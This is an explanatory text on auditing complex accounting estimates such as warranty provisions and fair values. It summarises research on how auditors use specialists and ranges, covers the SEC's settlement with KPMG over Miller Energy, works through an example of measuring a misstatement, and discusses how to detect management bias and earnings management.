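An auditor can carry out all these tests and still accept a bad estimate. For *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers*, Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015) interviewed 24 very experienced auditors about how they audited fair values, impairments (write-downs of assets that have lost value) and other complex estimates. The auditors overwhelmingly chose to test the details of management's estimate over the other approaches the standards allow. Their descriptions showed that they verified management's claims one at a time instead of critically analysing the estimate as a whole.

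The problems the auditors described fit this pattern. The auditors failed to notice when an estimate was inconsistent with other company data or outside conditions, and they relied too heavily on specialists to find and challenge the critical assumptions.

This could happen at the manufacturer. One member of the audit team checks the 200,000 units against sales records, another checks the $150 against invoices, and a third files the engineers' report on the new part. Each test produces a satisfactory result. But the repair department's budget, the production records and the three earlier shortfalls are in other files, and nobody asks whether a 4% failure rate is believable in light of them. According to Emory Business' *Exploring the scholarly inquiry of Kathryn Kadous* (2015), the senior auditors who sign off on accounts must combine information from the company, several auditors working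 under them and specialists, so contradictory facts can reach the team through different people.

Griffith and colleagues trace the habit to two main causes. Standards and audit firms' policies emphasised verifying management's model, and firms divided the necessary knowledge between auditors and specialists. Auditors had taken an approach that suits accounts with little uncertainty and extended it to estimates. Checking each item against a document is often enough for such accounts, but it works less well for estimates. The way regulators inspected audits reinforced the habit, and firms were reluctant to give it up without a clearly better alternative.

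These causes are the researchers' interpretation of 24 interviews, too few to show how common the problem was across all audits. The interviews also took place before the PCAOB and the IAASB rewrote their standards on estimates. The new standards put more emphasis on contradictory evidence, but they still divide the testing of management's process into methods, data and assumptions, so an auditor could meet the requirements for each without considering the estimate as a whole.

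*Auditor Mindsets and Audits of Complex Estimates* (Griffith, Hammersley and colleagues, 2015) provides more direct evidence about how auditors think. It tested an intervention that put auditors in a deliberative mindset, in which people weigh a question openly before they turn to carrying out a decision. The intervention made auditors better at identifying unreasonable estimates. They picked up more contradictory information from different parts of the audit, used it in their analysis and thought more critically about the evidence. Further analysis indicated that they were thinking differently, not simply working harder. An experiment cannot reproduce the deadlines and client relationships of a real audit, but the results suggest that a change in approach may achieve more than extra hours spent on the same checks.

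### What auditors do with specialists' warnings

Bringing in specialists may not fully make up for gaps in an auditor's knowledge. For *The Role of Valuation Specialists in Auditing Complex Estimates*, Griffith (2014) interviewed 28 auditors who had worked extensively with valuation specialists. The specialists did many of the hardest and most important parts of the work, but the auditors drew the overall conclusions and tended to make the specialists' work fit the audit team's existing view.

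Griffith then ran an experiment on caveats, which are reservations that specialists attach to otherwise clean results. Auditors evaluated a biased estimate that came with a specialist's work. Auditors who considered the client less credible made better judgments when the specialist included a caveat, but those who considered the client more credible discounted the caveat and judged the biased estimate more reasonable.

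In the manufacturer's audit, an engineer might approve the tests of the new part but add that they covered only three months of use. For a warranty that runs much longer, that reservation could be the most important sentence in the engineer's report. An auditor who trusts the finance director may read it as routine caution, even though the director's trustworthiness doesn't make up for the short test period.

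Griffith and Hammersley reused the same 28 auditor interviews from 2012 and added 2015 interviews with 14 specialists. Their 2019 paper was a preliminary draft, and University of Georgia's *Jacqueline S. Hammersley* dates the journal version to 2023. The auditors named the specialist in about 93% of their descriptions of who evaluated the valuation method. For the assumptions behind fair values, the share was about 70%. The specialists mostly handled assumptions that required market knowledge, such as discount rates, and left the auditors to handle those that required knowledge of the client.

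While finalising their audits, auditors filtered the information that passed between specialists and clients and edited the specialists' work. They sometimes deleted material they considered unnecessary or set aside issues the specialists had raised. Some editing is legitimate, since a specialist may misunderstand a contract that the auditor knows well. But the auditor may lack the knowledge to recognise an important warning. The specialists' accounts supported those of the auditors, which makes it less likely that the auditors were remembering only a few unusual cases.

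Griffith and Hammersley expected the amended PCAOB rules to change little in practice. The rules improve communication, but auditors still do not have to learn valuation and can still alter specialists' work, and the rules cannot remove the uncertainty in the estimates. Griffith and Hammersley based this prediction on interviews conducted under the old rules, so it does not show how auditors have behaved under the new ones.

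### KPMG and the Alaskan oil properties

A US enforcement case shows how badly an audit of an estimate can go wrong. The SEC (2017) announced a settlement with KPMG, one of the world's largest accounting firms, over its audit of Miller Energy Resources. Miller Energy had bought oil and gas interests in Alaska for less than $5 million and valued them at about $500 million.

KPMG became the company's auditor in 2011, the year after the purchase, and issued an unqualified report (an opinion without reservations). According to the SEC, the firm and John Riordan, the partner in charge, did not properly assess the risks of taking on the client or properly staff the audit. They knew facts that should have raised serious doubts about the valuation but did not adequately address them. They also did not detect that the company had counted certain fixed assets twice.

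Several of the tests described above apply directly to these failures. Checking the data should include making sure that no asset is counted twice. Comparing the valuation with market information would have shown the gap between it and the purchase price. A gap this large needs convincing evidence, even though a low price does not prove the valuation wrong, because a seller in difficulty may accept much less than an asset is worth. Checking the individual inputs to the valuation model would not explain why the seller had accepted so little. The SEC also found that the auditors knew of troubling facts, which shows that auditors need to act on contradictory evidence as well as collect it.

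KPMG agreed to a censure and paid more than $6.2 million: all the audit fees it had received from Miller Energy (about $4.68 million), $558,319 in interest and a $1 million penalty. Riordan agreed to pay $25,000 and to be suspended from practising before the SEC as an accountant, with the right to apply for reinstatement after two years. Both settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested the SEC's account. The SEC had charged Miller Energy with accounting fraud in 2015, and the company later settled.

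SEC staff later recommended combining the money from the KPMG and Miller Energy cases into one fund for investors who lost money because of the overvaluation and the audit failures. According to the SEC, the staff believed these investors' losses exceeded the amount available.

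## Building an independent estimate or range

An auditor who tests management's process works from management's reasoning and can miss what management missed. The auditor can also work out their own amount, or a range of reasonable amounts, and compare it with the figure in the accounts. The manufacturer's warranty provision is a good candidate because the last three provisions fell short and this year's $1.2 million assumes a 4% failure rate, lower than the 4.8% in the company's repair records.

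### Ways to build one

An independent estimate doesn't have to start from nothing. Under PCAOB rules, auditors use "some or all" of their own methods, data and assumptions, and they can take the rest from the company or a third party. The international text that AASC adopted lists several ways to do it. For the manufacturer, they would look like this:

- **A different model.** The auditor could use a commercial model, or build one, that predicts failures from the age of each unit instead of applying one rate to all of them.
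- **Management's model with other inputs.** The auditor could keep the formula of units × failure rate × repair cost and replace the 4% and the $150.
- **Comparable items or transactions.** Repair rates for a similar product could serve as a guide, after allowing for the differences. For a building, the auditor might look at recent sales of similar buildings.
- **A specialist.** An engineer could build the model or supply the failure rate.

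The auditor can also estimate just one part of the figure. If only the 4% failure rate is in doubt, the auditor can develop a range for it and accept the unit count and repair cost after testing them.

These approaches catch different errors. Putting a new failure rate into management's formula will not reveal a fault in the formula, but using a different model might, for example by showing that most failures occur late in the warranty period. Two models rarely produce the same estimate, though, and the auditor then has to find out whether management's model or the new one caused the difference.

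This is one reason auditors need to understand management's process even when they develop their own figure. An auditor who did not know that some warranties cover only parts would overestimate the cost of repairs and might blame management for the difference.

The accounting framework can determine what the auditor should estimate. Suppose the manufacturer faces a lawsuit with a 60% chance of costing nothing and a 40% chance of costing $1 million. The most likely outcome is zero, but the probability-weighted average is $400,000. If the framework prescribes one of these measures and the auditor calculates the other, the auditor's figure will differ from management's by $400,000 even if management has made no mistake.

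Auditors can also take over only some of the work. Ethical rules prohibit them from assuming management's responsibilities, and some respondents to the 2017 draft of ISA 540 (Revised) feared that developing an estimate could threaten the auditor's independence. So when management has dealt poorly with the uncertainty, the IAASB has auditors ask it for more work before developing their own estimate. If that fails and auditors cannot practicably develop an estimate either, they must consider the effect on the audit opinion.

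### What auditors must test when they borrow

Suppose the manufacturer's sales records omit 20,000 units that are under warranty. If the auditor takes the unit count from those records without testing it, both estimates will leave out the same units, and comparing them will never reveal the omission. The PCAOB therefore sets requirements according to where each ingredient comes from:

| Ingredient | What the auditor must do |
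|---|---|
| The auditor's own assumption or method | Have a reasonable basis for it |
| Data or assumptions from a third party | Evaluate their relevance and reliability |
| The company's data | Test them as if testing management's process, including their accuracy and completeness |
| The company's significant assumptions | Evaluate whether they are reasonable, individually and in combination |
| The company's method | Evaluate whether it complies with the framework and suits the item |

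ISA 540 (Revised) requires the auditor to address the same questions about methods, assumptions and data whether they come from management or from the auditor. An auditor who uses an independent estimate therefore still has to perform the tests in the previous section, except on the parts of management's work that the auditor has replaced.

Auditors need to take particular care with third-party information when checking the fair value of an investment. Many get prices from subscription pricing services. The PCAOB requires the auditor to consider whether the service has experience with that type of investment, whether its method complies with the accounting framework, and whether the company's management can influence the service. If the service inferred the price from trades in similar investments, the auditor must also examine how it chose and used those trades.

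Under AASC's text, a broker's quote carries more weight if it is a binding offer and the broker trades in that type of investment. If several independent sources agree, the auditor may need less evidence about each one. If they disagree, the auditor may look for the reason. One source may be using current prices and another future prices, or the disagreement may reflect real uncertainty that the company should disclose.

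### Only reasonable, supported amounts

Under both standards, a range can include only amounts that are reasonable under the accounting framework and supported by sufficient appropriate evidence. This excludes many possible outcomes. For example, every unit under warranty could conceivably fail, but that possibility alone does not justify including a 100% failure rate in the range.

Under AASC's text, the auditor is likely to obtain evidence that the two ends of the range are reasonable, which supports the amounts between them without separate evidence for each. This works well for a failure rate, because if 4.5% and 5.5% are both reasonable, it is hard to see why 5% would not be. It works less well for the lawsuit, which will cost either nothing or $1 million. No outcome lies between those ends, so the auditor would need to check what the framework requires management to measure.

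For the manufacturer, suppose the auditor settles on failure rates from 4.5% to 5.5% and repair costs from $150 to $165. Each of the four numbers needs support:

- **4.5%.** This is roughly the rate that follows from the production records if only the 80,000 units with the new part fail at 4%. The low end therefore already assumes that the redesign works as the engineers predicted.
- **5.5%.** The workshop's latest records show older units failing faster than before. The high end assumes that this continues and that the new part helps little.
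- **$150.** This is the average on the workshop's invoices for the year.
- **$165.** The workshop proposed this price in November, and the two companies were still negotiating at the year-end.

The four combinations give these provisions:

| Failure rate | Expected repairs | Provision at $150 per repair | Provision at $165 per repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 9,000 | $1,350,000 | $1,485,000 |
| 5.5% | 11,000 | $1,650,000 | $1,815,000 |

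The auditor's range runs from $1.35 million to $1.815 million. The low end assumes that the failure rate and the average repair cost are both low, and the high end assumes that both are high, so the auditor has to consider whether those combinations make sense. If the extra failures at the 5.5% rate mostly involve a cheap switch, the average repair would cost less, and the auditor should not combine 5.5% with $165. The top of the range would then have to come down, even though the evidence supports each number separately.

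The current rule reversed the approach of the previous ISA 540, under which the auditor narrowed a range until every outcome left in it was reasonable. Under its guidance, a range no wider than performance materiality was ordinarily adequate. Performance materiality is an amount below overall materiality that auditors use in planning to allow for errors they do not find.

The IAASB reported concerns that the narrowing approach could leave ranges inappropriately wide because the standard did not explain what made an outcome reasonable. An auditor who narrows a wide range by removing amounts may keep every amount that cannot be ruled out. Under the new rule, the auditor needs positive support for the amounts included. Most respondents to the 2017 draft supported the change, often calling it more effective.

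### Measuring the misstatement from the nearest end

Management's $1.2 million falls below the range. Under both standards, the misstatement is the distance to the nearest reasonable amount:

$1,350,000 − $1,200,000 = $150,000

This is below the $250,000 materiality level, so it would not materially misstate the accounts on its own. The midpoint of the range is $1,582,500, and the $382,500 difference between it and management's lower figure is well over materiality.

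The auditor uses the nearest end of the range because management may choose any reasonable amount. Raising the provision to $1.35 million is the smallest change that makes it acceptable, and the auditor has no basis for insisting on more. The corrected provision would still be the lowest reasonable amount, which matters if several of the company's estimates are at whichever end of their ranges favours management.

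Under the PCAOB's rules, the auditor still reports the $150,000 to management, which can correct it, and adds it to the other misstatements in the accounts. As the total approaches the materiality level, undetected errors become more likely to push it over, and the auditor may have to do more work or make sure management corrects the accounts. A small misstatement could also be material if it is deliberate.

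The size of the misstatement depends only on the lower end of the range. If the evidence ruled out failure rates below 4.9%, the lowest reasonable provision would be $1.47 million, leaving a material misstatement of $270,000. Raising the upper failure rate from 5.5% to 7% would not change the misstatement. The auditor should therefore examine most closely the evidence for the end of the range nearest management's figure.

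Greater uncertainty can also make the measured misstatement smaller. Suppose the auditor had enough evidence to limit the range to $100,000 on either side of the same midpoint. The lower end would be $1,482,500 and the misstatement would be $282,500. The actual range extends $232,500 on either side, so the misstatement is only $150,000. An auditor who wanted to avoid a dispute with the client could reduce it further by extending the range downwards, and it would disappear if the range included a 4% failure rate. The rule against unsupported amounts is the main protection against this, because the auditor can't include 4% just because they haven't disproved it.

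### When the choice of a point or a range decides the result

Under AASC's text, the choice between a single amount and a range depends on the nature of the estimate and the auditor's judgment. A single amount may work well when outcomes vary little and the auditor can be precise. In other cases, the choice can determine whether a misstatement is material.

Suppose one auditor of the manufacturer uses the full range and another concludes that the evidence supports a single amount of $1,582,500. The table shows the misstatement each would find if management recorded $1.2 million, and if it recorded $1.4 million instead:

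| Management records | Auditor uses the range, either standard | Auditor uses $1,582,500, ISA 540 (Revised) | Auditor uses $1,582,500, PCAOB |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.2 million | $150,000 | $382,500 | $382,500, if this is the reasonable estimate that the auditor has determined |
| $1.4 million | None | $182,500 | Ordinarily none, if $1.4 million is reasonable and management followed the framework |

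In the first row, the choice moves the misstatement from below materiality to above it. In the second row, the two standards appear to conflict. Paragraph A139 of ISA 540 (Revised) treats the difference between management's figure and an amount that the evidence supports as a misstatement. Under the note to paragraph 13 of AS 2810, that difference is ordinarily not a misstatement if management's figure is also reasonable.

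The two standards may conflict less in practice than they appear to. An auditor who considers both $1.4 million and $1,582,500 reasonable has in effect found a range, and management's figure would then be acceptable under both standards. The standards conflict only if the auditor treats one amount as the single supported answer while still considering another reasonable.

Respondents to an earlier revision of ISA 540 objected to this treatment of single amounts. They doubted that auditors could produce a more precise figure than management could, and questioned calling the difference a misstatement. When IAASB staff explained the revision in December 2006, they defended the treatment as reflecting a reasonable difference of opinion. They accepted that such cases were likely to be rare unless management had made a factual error, such as a miscalculation.

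The manufacturer's auditor has little reason to use a single amount. The midpoint is only the result of arithmetic, and no separate evidence supports it. Combining the middle failure rate of 5% with the middle repair cost of $157.50 would give $1,575,000, a different middle amount from the same inputs.

### Ranges wider than materiality

The manufacturer's range is $465,000 wide, almost twice materiality. Management could record either $1.35 million or $1.815 million and the auditor would have to accept it, even though the difference in profit is large enough to affect readers' decisions.

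AASC's text permits this and acknowledges that a range may be several times materiality. Such wide ranges are more common in banking and insurance, where estimates are often highly uncertain. They are also more likely when auditors base materiality on profit and profit is small relative to the company's assets or debts. A bank's annual profit may be small compared with the loans it holds, so a slight change in its expected loss rate can change its estimated losses by a large amount relative to that profit.

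In its 2006 revision, the IAASB considered capping the width of an auditor's range and decided against it. According to its staff, estimates in some industries are so large and uncertain that auditors may be unable to narrow the range to the usual width. This doesn't make the outcomes unreasonable if management has properly evaluated the valid alternatives. With a cap, auditors would have to claim more precision than the evidence allows or treat real uncertainty as a failure by management.

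However, a wide range should make the auditor suspicious, because the width may come from a lack of work rather than from the estimate itself. AASC's text suggests that the auditor reconsider whether there is enough evidence for the amounts in the range. The manufacturer's auditor might narrow the range by asking the workshop for failures by part version, or by waiting for the price negotiations to finish. The 2006 staff document also suggests checking whether the estimate meets the framework's conditions for inclusion in the accounts.

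### Why disclosure matters more

If reasonable amounts differ by more than materiality, readers need to know how far the cost might vary and why, not just the recorded figure. Under AASC's text, the auditor's evaluation of the disclosures then becomes "increasingly important", especially whether they convey the high uncertainty and the range of possible outcomes. An auditor who develops a range must always obtain evidence about the disclosures on uncertainty.

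Suppose the manufacturer corrects its provision to $1.35 million. Readers would learn very little if the note only called this amount "management's best estimate." In a better note, management would mention the new part and explain that it assumed repair prices would stay the same, that reasonable estimates go up to about $1.8 million, and that each percentage point in the failure rate changes the provision by $300,000 at current repair prices.

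The accounting framework sets the compulsory disclosures, but the auditor may decide that fair presentation requires further ones. If management refuses to add them, the auditor can conclude that the accounts are materially misstated even though the recorded amount is within the range. If the estimate required significant attention from the auditor, it may also be a key audit matter, which auditors describe in their published report.

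In 2008, during the subprime lending crisis, the SEC encouraged companies to disclose ranges of possible fair values and their reasons for choosing the amount they recorded. *The Effects of Uncertainty and Disclosure on Auditors' Fair Value Materiality Decisions* (Griffin, 2010) recounts that investor groups worried companies would mislead investors with overly optimistic ranges. Supporters thought the additional information was worth that risk. Auditors share the investor groups' concern, because a disclosed range that omits plausible unfavourable values makes the recorded figure look safer than it is.

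### How auditors respond to ranges and disclosure

Griffin's study, a doctoral dissertation, tested how uncertainty and disclosure affect auditors' willingness to make clients change a fair value. Auditors evaluated a case in one of eight versions, which combined three variations:

- **How subjective the inputs were.** US accounting rules divide the inputs for fair values into three levels. Level 1 inputs are quoted prices for identical items in active markets. Griffin used Level 2, which covers other information that can be observed, such as prices of similar items, and Level 3, which covers inputs that cannot be observed.
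- **How precise the outcome was.** The auditors saw either a narrow or a wide range of likely misstatement.
- **Whether the client provided extra disclosure.** Some versions of the accounts included a note with more information about the fair value, and others did not.

Griffin measured how likely the auditors were to require an adjustment and how large it would be. They were most likely to require one when the inputs were more subjective and the range was wide. This tendency disappeared when the client had added the note. In the journal article later published under the same title, Griffin (2014) writes that the likelihood "diminishes" with disclosure.

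The article describes the result as consistent with moral licensing, in which doing something good makes people feel freer to relax their standards. The client's extra openness seems to have made auditors more tolerant of possible misstatement in the recorded figure, which is a problem for any remedy that relies on disclosure. Griffin also cites evidence that investors treat information in the notes as less reliable than amounts in the main accounts, so good disclosure in the notes may not make up for a poor figure.

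When auditors required an adjustment, they calculated it from the nearest end of the range rather than the midpoint. For the manufacturer, the possible misstatement runs from $150,000 to $615,000, and auditors who behaved this way would ask for $150,000. The article describes this approach as consistent with strict application of auditing standards. A wide range sometimes made auditors more likely to require an adjustment, but the adjustment was smaller.

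In an earlier experiment by Nelson and colleagues (2005), which Griffin describes, auditors considered a misstatement in a company's provision for bad debts, shown either as a single amount or as a range. The two presentations were equivalent under US accounting rules, but auditors were significantly more likely to require an adjustment when they saw the range. Ranges may therefore make auditors more cautious about accepting a figure while reducing the correction they ask for. In both experiments, auditors made their decisions on paper, without a real client who might argue.

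Evidence from actual audits suggests that concern about uncertainty often leads to discussion but not to a change in the accounts. Cannon and Bedard (2017), in *Auditing Challenging Fair Value Measurements*, collected quantitative and qualitative data on individual audits, from the risk assessment to the final adjustments. They focused on fair values that were highly uncertain and subjective, relied on complex or significant assumptions, and involved several valuation techniques.

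Auditors assessed inherent risk as higher when uncertainty was higher, and these assessments predicted which audits would find problems. Work by valuation specialists was the most productive in finding them. Auditors were more likely to discuss an adjustment with the client when they had identified problems or were still concerned about uncertainty after testing, but adjustments were infrequent. Only stronger evidence and a broader set of problems explained the adjustments that lowered profit.

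That pattern may have arisen because management's figures were usually reasonable, or because the ranges were so wide that auditors could not show otherwise. The second explanation would fit the nearest-end rule, under which a general worry about uncertainty is not enough and an auditor needs evidence against the amounts closest to management's figure. The manufacturer's auditor has such evidence in the production records.

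### Can an audit give assurance on such figures?

Some researchers doubt that auditors can provide the assurance that current standards require for the most uncertain estimates. Christensen, Glover and Wood (2012) raised this concern about fair values in *Extreme Estimation Uncertainty in Fair Value Estimates*. They considered whether developments in regulation and standard-setting may together have come to require more than auditors can deliver, and discussed possible changes to both financial reporting and auditing standards.

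When the range for an estimate is several times wider than materiality, no amount of audit work could make the estimate accurate to within roughly the materiality level. A reader might still take the auditor's reasonable assurance to mean that every important figure is that accurate. Two companies in identical positions could record amounts at opposite ends of the range and both receive a clean opinion.

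Under the standards, the auditor gives assurance that the estimate and its disclosures are reasonable, not that they are correct. This position is consistent, and it explains how an auditor can honestly approve either $1.35 million or $1.815 million. But it means readers must rely on the disclosures, and the auditor's opinion is much less informative to someone who reads only the recorded figure.

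Bell and Griffin (2012), in *Commentary on auditing high-uncertainty fair value estimates*, also described how hard it is to obtain reasonable assurance on these figures. They proposed that companies disclose how accurate management's past estimates have been and how uncertain the current ones are. They also proposed changing the audit process and what auditors tell readers, and considered the whole package the most practical way to make such estimates more transparent and easier to verify.

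The manufacturer could publish its last three provisions next to the actual claims. Readers who knew nothing about the new part could then work out that similar shortfalls this year would mean claims of about $1.42 million to $1.46 million, which is within the auditor's range. Management would also have a reason to stop underestimating, because a fourth shortfall would be public.

A published record would be less useful for long-term loan losses and fair values, because the outcomes may take years to arrive or may reflect later news. Managers who want a good record could also set provisions too high, which would make the company look cautious while shifting profit into later years. Auditors may also demand fewer corrections to the recorded figure if they respond to a published record as they did to the extra note in Griffin's experiment.

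## Looking for management bias and reaching an overall conclusion

The manufacturer's management accepts the auditor's finding and raises the warranty provision from $1.2 million to $1.35 million, the lowest reasonable amount. Management may also have chosen the most favourable acceptable amount for other estimates. According to AASC's text, bias can be hard to detect in a single account, and auditors may see it only when they compare several estimates or years. Both standards therefore require auditors to consider the estimates together, even if each one is reasonable.

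### Signs of bias

One sign of management bias is that the assumptions all come from the favourable end of their ranges. The new $1.35 million warranty provision fits this pattern because it combines the lowest supported failure rate (4.5%) with the lowest supported repair cost ($150). Either value alone could be a fair reading of the evidence, but a neutral manager who sets many assumptions should sometimes choose values on the unfavourable side.

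Changes of method or assumption also need an explanation. Suppose the manufacturer normally spreads the cost of machinery over eight years but decides that this year's purchases, which cost $4 million, will last ten. The yearly cost falls from $500,000 to $400,000, so profit rises by $100,000. If engineers have found that the new machines wear more slowly, the change makes the accounts more accurate. But if nobody has learned anything new, the auditor has to ask why management now prefers ten years. The PCAOB also has auditors consider frequent changes that don't seem to follow from changing circumstances when they assess the risk of fraud.

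Management's response to errors provides more evidence about bias. Suppose the auditor finds $90,000 of sales that the company forgot to record and $100,000 of missing costs. Together the errors overstate profit by only $10,000. If management corrects the sales but not the costs, the overstatement grows to $100,000, even though the company has fixed an error. The auditor has to find out why management didn't correct the costs.

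Management can also accept a correction and then cancel its effect. Raising the warranty provision reduced the manufacturer's profit by $150,000. If the finance department then finds a $150,000 error in the opposite direction, profit returns to its old level. The error may be real, but the PCAOB requires the auditor to find out why nobody caught it earlier, consider what this implies about management's integrity and do more work on the risk of undetected errors. Messier and Schmidt (2018) cite research suggesting that auditors are more lenient about misstatements that offset each other, even when some are individually material and affect different accounts.

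Estimates can also move from one end of their ranges to the other. Suppose a reasonable allowance for unpaid customer bills was between $700,000 and $1 million in both of the last two years. Management recorded $1 million last year and $700,000 this year. Both figures are reasonable, and customers are no more likely to pay than before, but the change makes this year's profit $300,000 higher than if management had stayed at the top of the range. Management could use such changes to hold back profit in a good year and release it in a poor one, so auditors look for patterns of pessimism as well as optimism.

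### Adding up four estimates

The manufacturer's auditor has tested three other estimates and found them all reasonable. In each case, though, the evidence best supports a higher cost than management recorded:

| Estimate | Recorded | Best supported by the evidence | Added to profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty provision | $1,350,000 | $1,582,500 (midpoint of the range) | $232,500 |
| Unpaid customer bills | $700,000 | $800,000 | $100,000 |
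| Obsolete stock | $420,000 | $500,000 | $80,000 |
| Product returns | $480,000 | $600,000 | $120,000 |
| **Total** | **$2,950,000** | **$3,482,500** | **$532,500** |

The total gap is more than twice the $250,000 materiality level. But each recorded amount is within a range the auditor considers reasonable, so an auditor who added up only the misstatements in these estimates would get zero.

The midpoint for the warranty provision is only a rough substitute for a best-supported amount. But $1.35 million is the lowest reasonable figure, so any better-supported figure must be higher. The other three gaps alone total $300,000, which is still above materiality.

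An earlier version of the PCAOB's fraud standard, which applied to periods beginning on or after December 15, 2002, already required auditors to reconsider the estimates as a whole if individually reasonable figures suggested possible bias.

### Could the pattern be chance?

If each estimate were equally likely to fall on either side of its best-supported amount, and the four were independent, the probability that all four would raise profit is:

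½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/16, or 6.25%

That is low enough to justify questions, but it is not the probability that this management is neutral. Imagine 320 companies, of which 16 slant all their estimates to raise profit and 304 are neutral. About 19 of the neutral companies would show four profit-raising gaps by chance, so more than half of the 35 companies with this pattern would be neutral. If 64 of the 320 companies slanted their estimates, only 16 of the 80 with the pattern would be neutral. The auditor's suspicion should therefore depend on what else they know about the company.

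The estimates may not be independent either. Management might have based its figures for unpaid bills, obsolete stock and returns on the same optimistic sales forecast. Those three gaps would then have a single cause, and the probability of the pattern would be closer to one in four.

The auditor must also choose which estimates to examine before seeing which way they lean. Four gaps that raise profit are much weaker evidence of bias if the gaps in eight other estimates mostly reduce it. The three earlier warranty shortfalls from the retrospective review add to the suspicion, but the same process probably produced this year's figure, so they are not fully separate evidence.

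### Separating optimism from intent

Ruling out chance does not prove dishonesty, because managers who sincerely believe in a redesigned part can also produce biased estimates. The auditor can respond to honest optimism by challenging the assumptions. Under ISA 540 (Revised), bias is fraudulent if management intends to mislead, and the auditor then has to question whatever else management has told them.

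The evidence that could distinguish the explanations includes the following:

| What the auditor checks | Fits chance or honest optimism | Suggests deliberate bias |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Bonuses and loan terms do not depend on this year's profit | The extra $532,500 takes profit past a bonus target |
| Timing | Management settled the estimates before it knew the year's profit | Management lowered them after the draft accounts missed the target |
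| Internal plans | Managers use the same hopeful assumptions to run the business | Budgets assume higher costs than the accounts do |
| Response to questions | Management explains its choices and reconsiders them when shown contrary evidence | Management gives vague answers, delays or presses the audit team to drop the matter |
| Earlier years | Errors fall on both sides | Estimates move with the need for profit |

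An incentive alone is weak evidence of bias, since almost every management benefits from higher profit. Internal plans are more useful, because managers who believe a forecast would normally use it in their own budgets. If the manufacturer's finance director knew that the repair department had budgeted for more repairs than the original provision assumed, honest optimism is a less convincing explanation for the low provision.

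### Why an indicator is not a misstatement

The financial reporting framework permits each of the four recorded amounts, and the pattern does not show which of them should change or by how much. AASC's text therefore does not treat indicators of possible bias as misstatements in themselves, although it recognises that the evidence may sometimes point to a misstatement.

The auditor still has to act on an indicator. The auditor may talk further with management, re-examine the evidence for the assumptions and raise the assessment of risk. At the manufacturer, the auditor might find that the low end of the range for product returns depends on an unusually good month. Removing that month would raise the lowest reasonable amount, and part of the $120,000 gap could become a misstatement.

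If the auditor concludes that management's judgments are biased, the PCAOB requires the auditor to evaluate whether the effect of the bias, together with any uncorrected misstatements, makes the accounts materially misstated. Its standard has no formula for measuring that effect. The $532,500 is a natural starting point, but it may be too high, because a neutral management could also have chosen some amounts below the best-supported ones.

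### Evidence that companies manage earnings through estimates

*Warranty Reserve* (Cohen, Darrough and colleagues, 2008) looked for this behaviour in warranty provisions, which US companies have had to disclose in detail since 2003. It studied 600 companies' quarterly disclosures up to 2006. Companies that narrowly avoided a loss or a fall in earnings reported significantly lower warranty expenses than other companies. The average warranty expense was about 11% of operating income, so a fairly small reduction could be enough to reach a target. The published version (Cohen and colleagues, 2011) also reports that the stock market recognised the understated liabilities of companies that managed their earnings.

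However, lower warranty costs can also reflect better products. In the second quarter of 2003, General Motors reported earnings of $1.58 per share, of which 36 cents came from reducing its warranty reserve. Warranty Week's *GM's Warranty Reserves* (2003) reports that the company attributed the reduction to improved product quality, while analysts said it lowered the quality of GM's earnings. An auditor would need repair records to decide between these explanations, because the amount and direction of the change fit both.

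Seidel, Simon and Stephens (2020), in *Management bias across multiple accounting estimates*, examined several estimates together, using hand-collected data on manufacturers. They found that companies that met or just beat analysts' forecasts tended to have more profit-raising bias across their estimates. The relationship weakened after the PCAOB issued standards that drew auditors' attention to bias across multiple estimates. But companies then made more use of unexpected exclusions from their "non-GAAP" earnings, which are profit figures calculated outside the official accounting rules. Auditors check these exclusions less closely, so some companies may have turned to them instead of biased estimates to meet forecasts.

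An auditor who only counts how many changes in estimates raise or reduce income can miss bias in their timing. *Mandatory Disclosure and Management Discretion* (Albrecht, Kim and Lee, 2020) examines 2,293 material changes in estimates that US companies disclosed between late 2005 and 2015. About 51% raised income and 39% reduced it, and the average effects were similar in size, at roughly nine to ten cents per share. Yet 26% of the companies that made an income-raising change moved from missing the analysts' forecast to meeting or beating it, while only 9% of those that made an income-reducing change moved from meeting or beating the forecast to missing it. Managers seem to have raised income when they needed to reach the forecast and reduced it when they could still reach the forecast afterward.

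According to the news site CFO Dive, researchers at the University of Richmond and Christopher Newport University found similar timing in 4,452 changes to estimates between 2006 and 2018. They assumed that most of the changes were justified and reasonable, according to the law-firm blog Cooley PubCo (2021). Management can therefore have good reasons for a new estimate and still choose a convenient quarter to introduce it.

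Accounting researchers disagree about how much such patterns prove. *Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management* (Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek, 2025) describes a critique by Ball, who argued that researchers used inadequate methods and claimed implausibly large effects. He also questioned how academics could detect distortions from public data when auditors with far better information apparently could not.

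Gerakos and colleagues instead looked for expenses that companies had recorded late. If a company understates its bad debts by $10 this year, its profit will be $10 lower in a later year when the customers fail to pay. Honest errors reverse in the same way, so they compared companies that had just met or beaten their fourth-quarter forecasts with companies that had just missed them. Earnings were less persistent at the companies that met or beat their forecasts, because those companies recorded more of these delayed expenses. This supports the view that some companies manage earnings through estimates, but it cannot show that a particular company did so.

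### How often auditors require corrections

*Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions* (Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley, 2002) reports a survey that asked 253 auditors at one large firm to describe clients they believed had tried to manage earnings. The auditors recalled 515 attempts and required adjustments in 44% of them. They let 21% stand because they believed the client had complied with the accounting rules, and another 17% because they lacked convincing evidence that the client was wrong. The remaining 18% went uncorrected for other reasons, usually because the amounts were immaterial.

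Nelson and colleagues found that the auditors were more likely to require adjustments when an attempt raised current profit, when they considered it material, or when the client was small. They were less likely to require them when the accounting rules were imprecise and the client had not structured a transaction around them. Estimates often fall into this category because the rules leave room for judgment. The survey covered only attempts that the auditors noticed and remembered, so it cannot show how often managers succeeded undetected.

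Evidence from China suggests that audits correct some of the overstatement. *Earnings management, audit adjustments, and the financing of corporate acquisitions* (Lennox, Wang and Wu) studied companies that paid for acquisitions with their own shares and so had a reason to inflate their earnings first. It found that auditors made larger downward adjustments immediately before these deals. But *The effect of audit adjustments on earnings quality* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang) found that adjustments did not reduce the break in the distribution of company earnings around zero, which researchers often read as a sign that companies are avoiding small losses. The adjustments did improve other measures of earnings quality.

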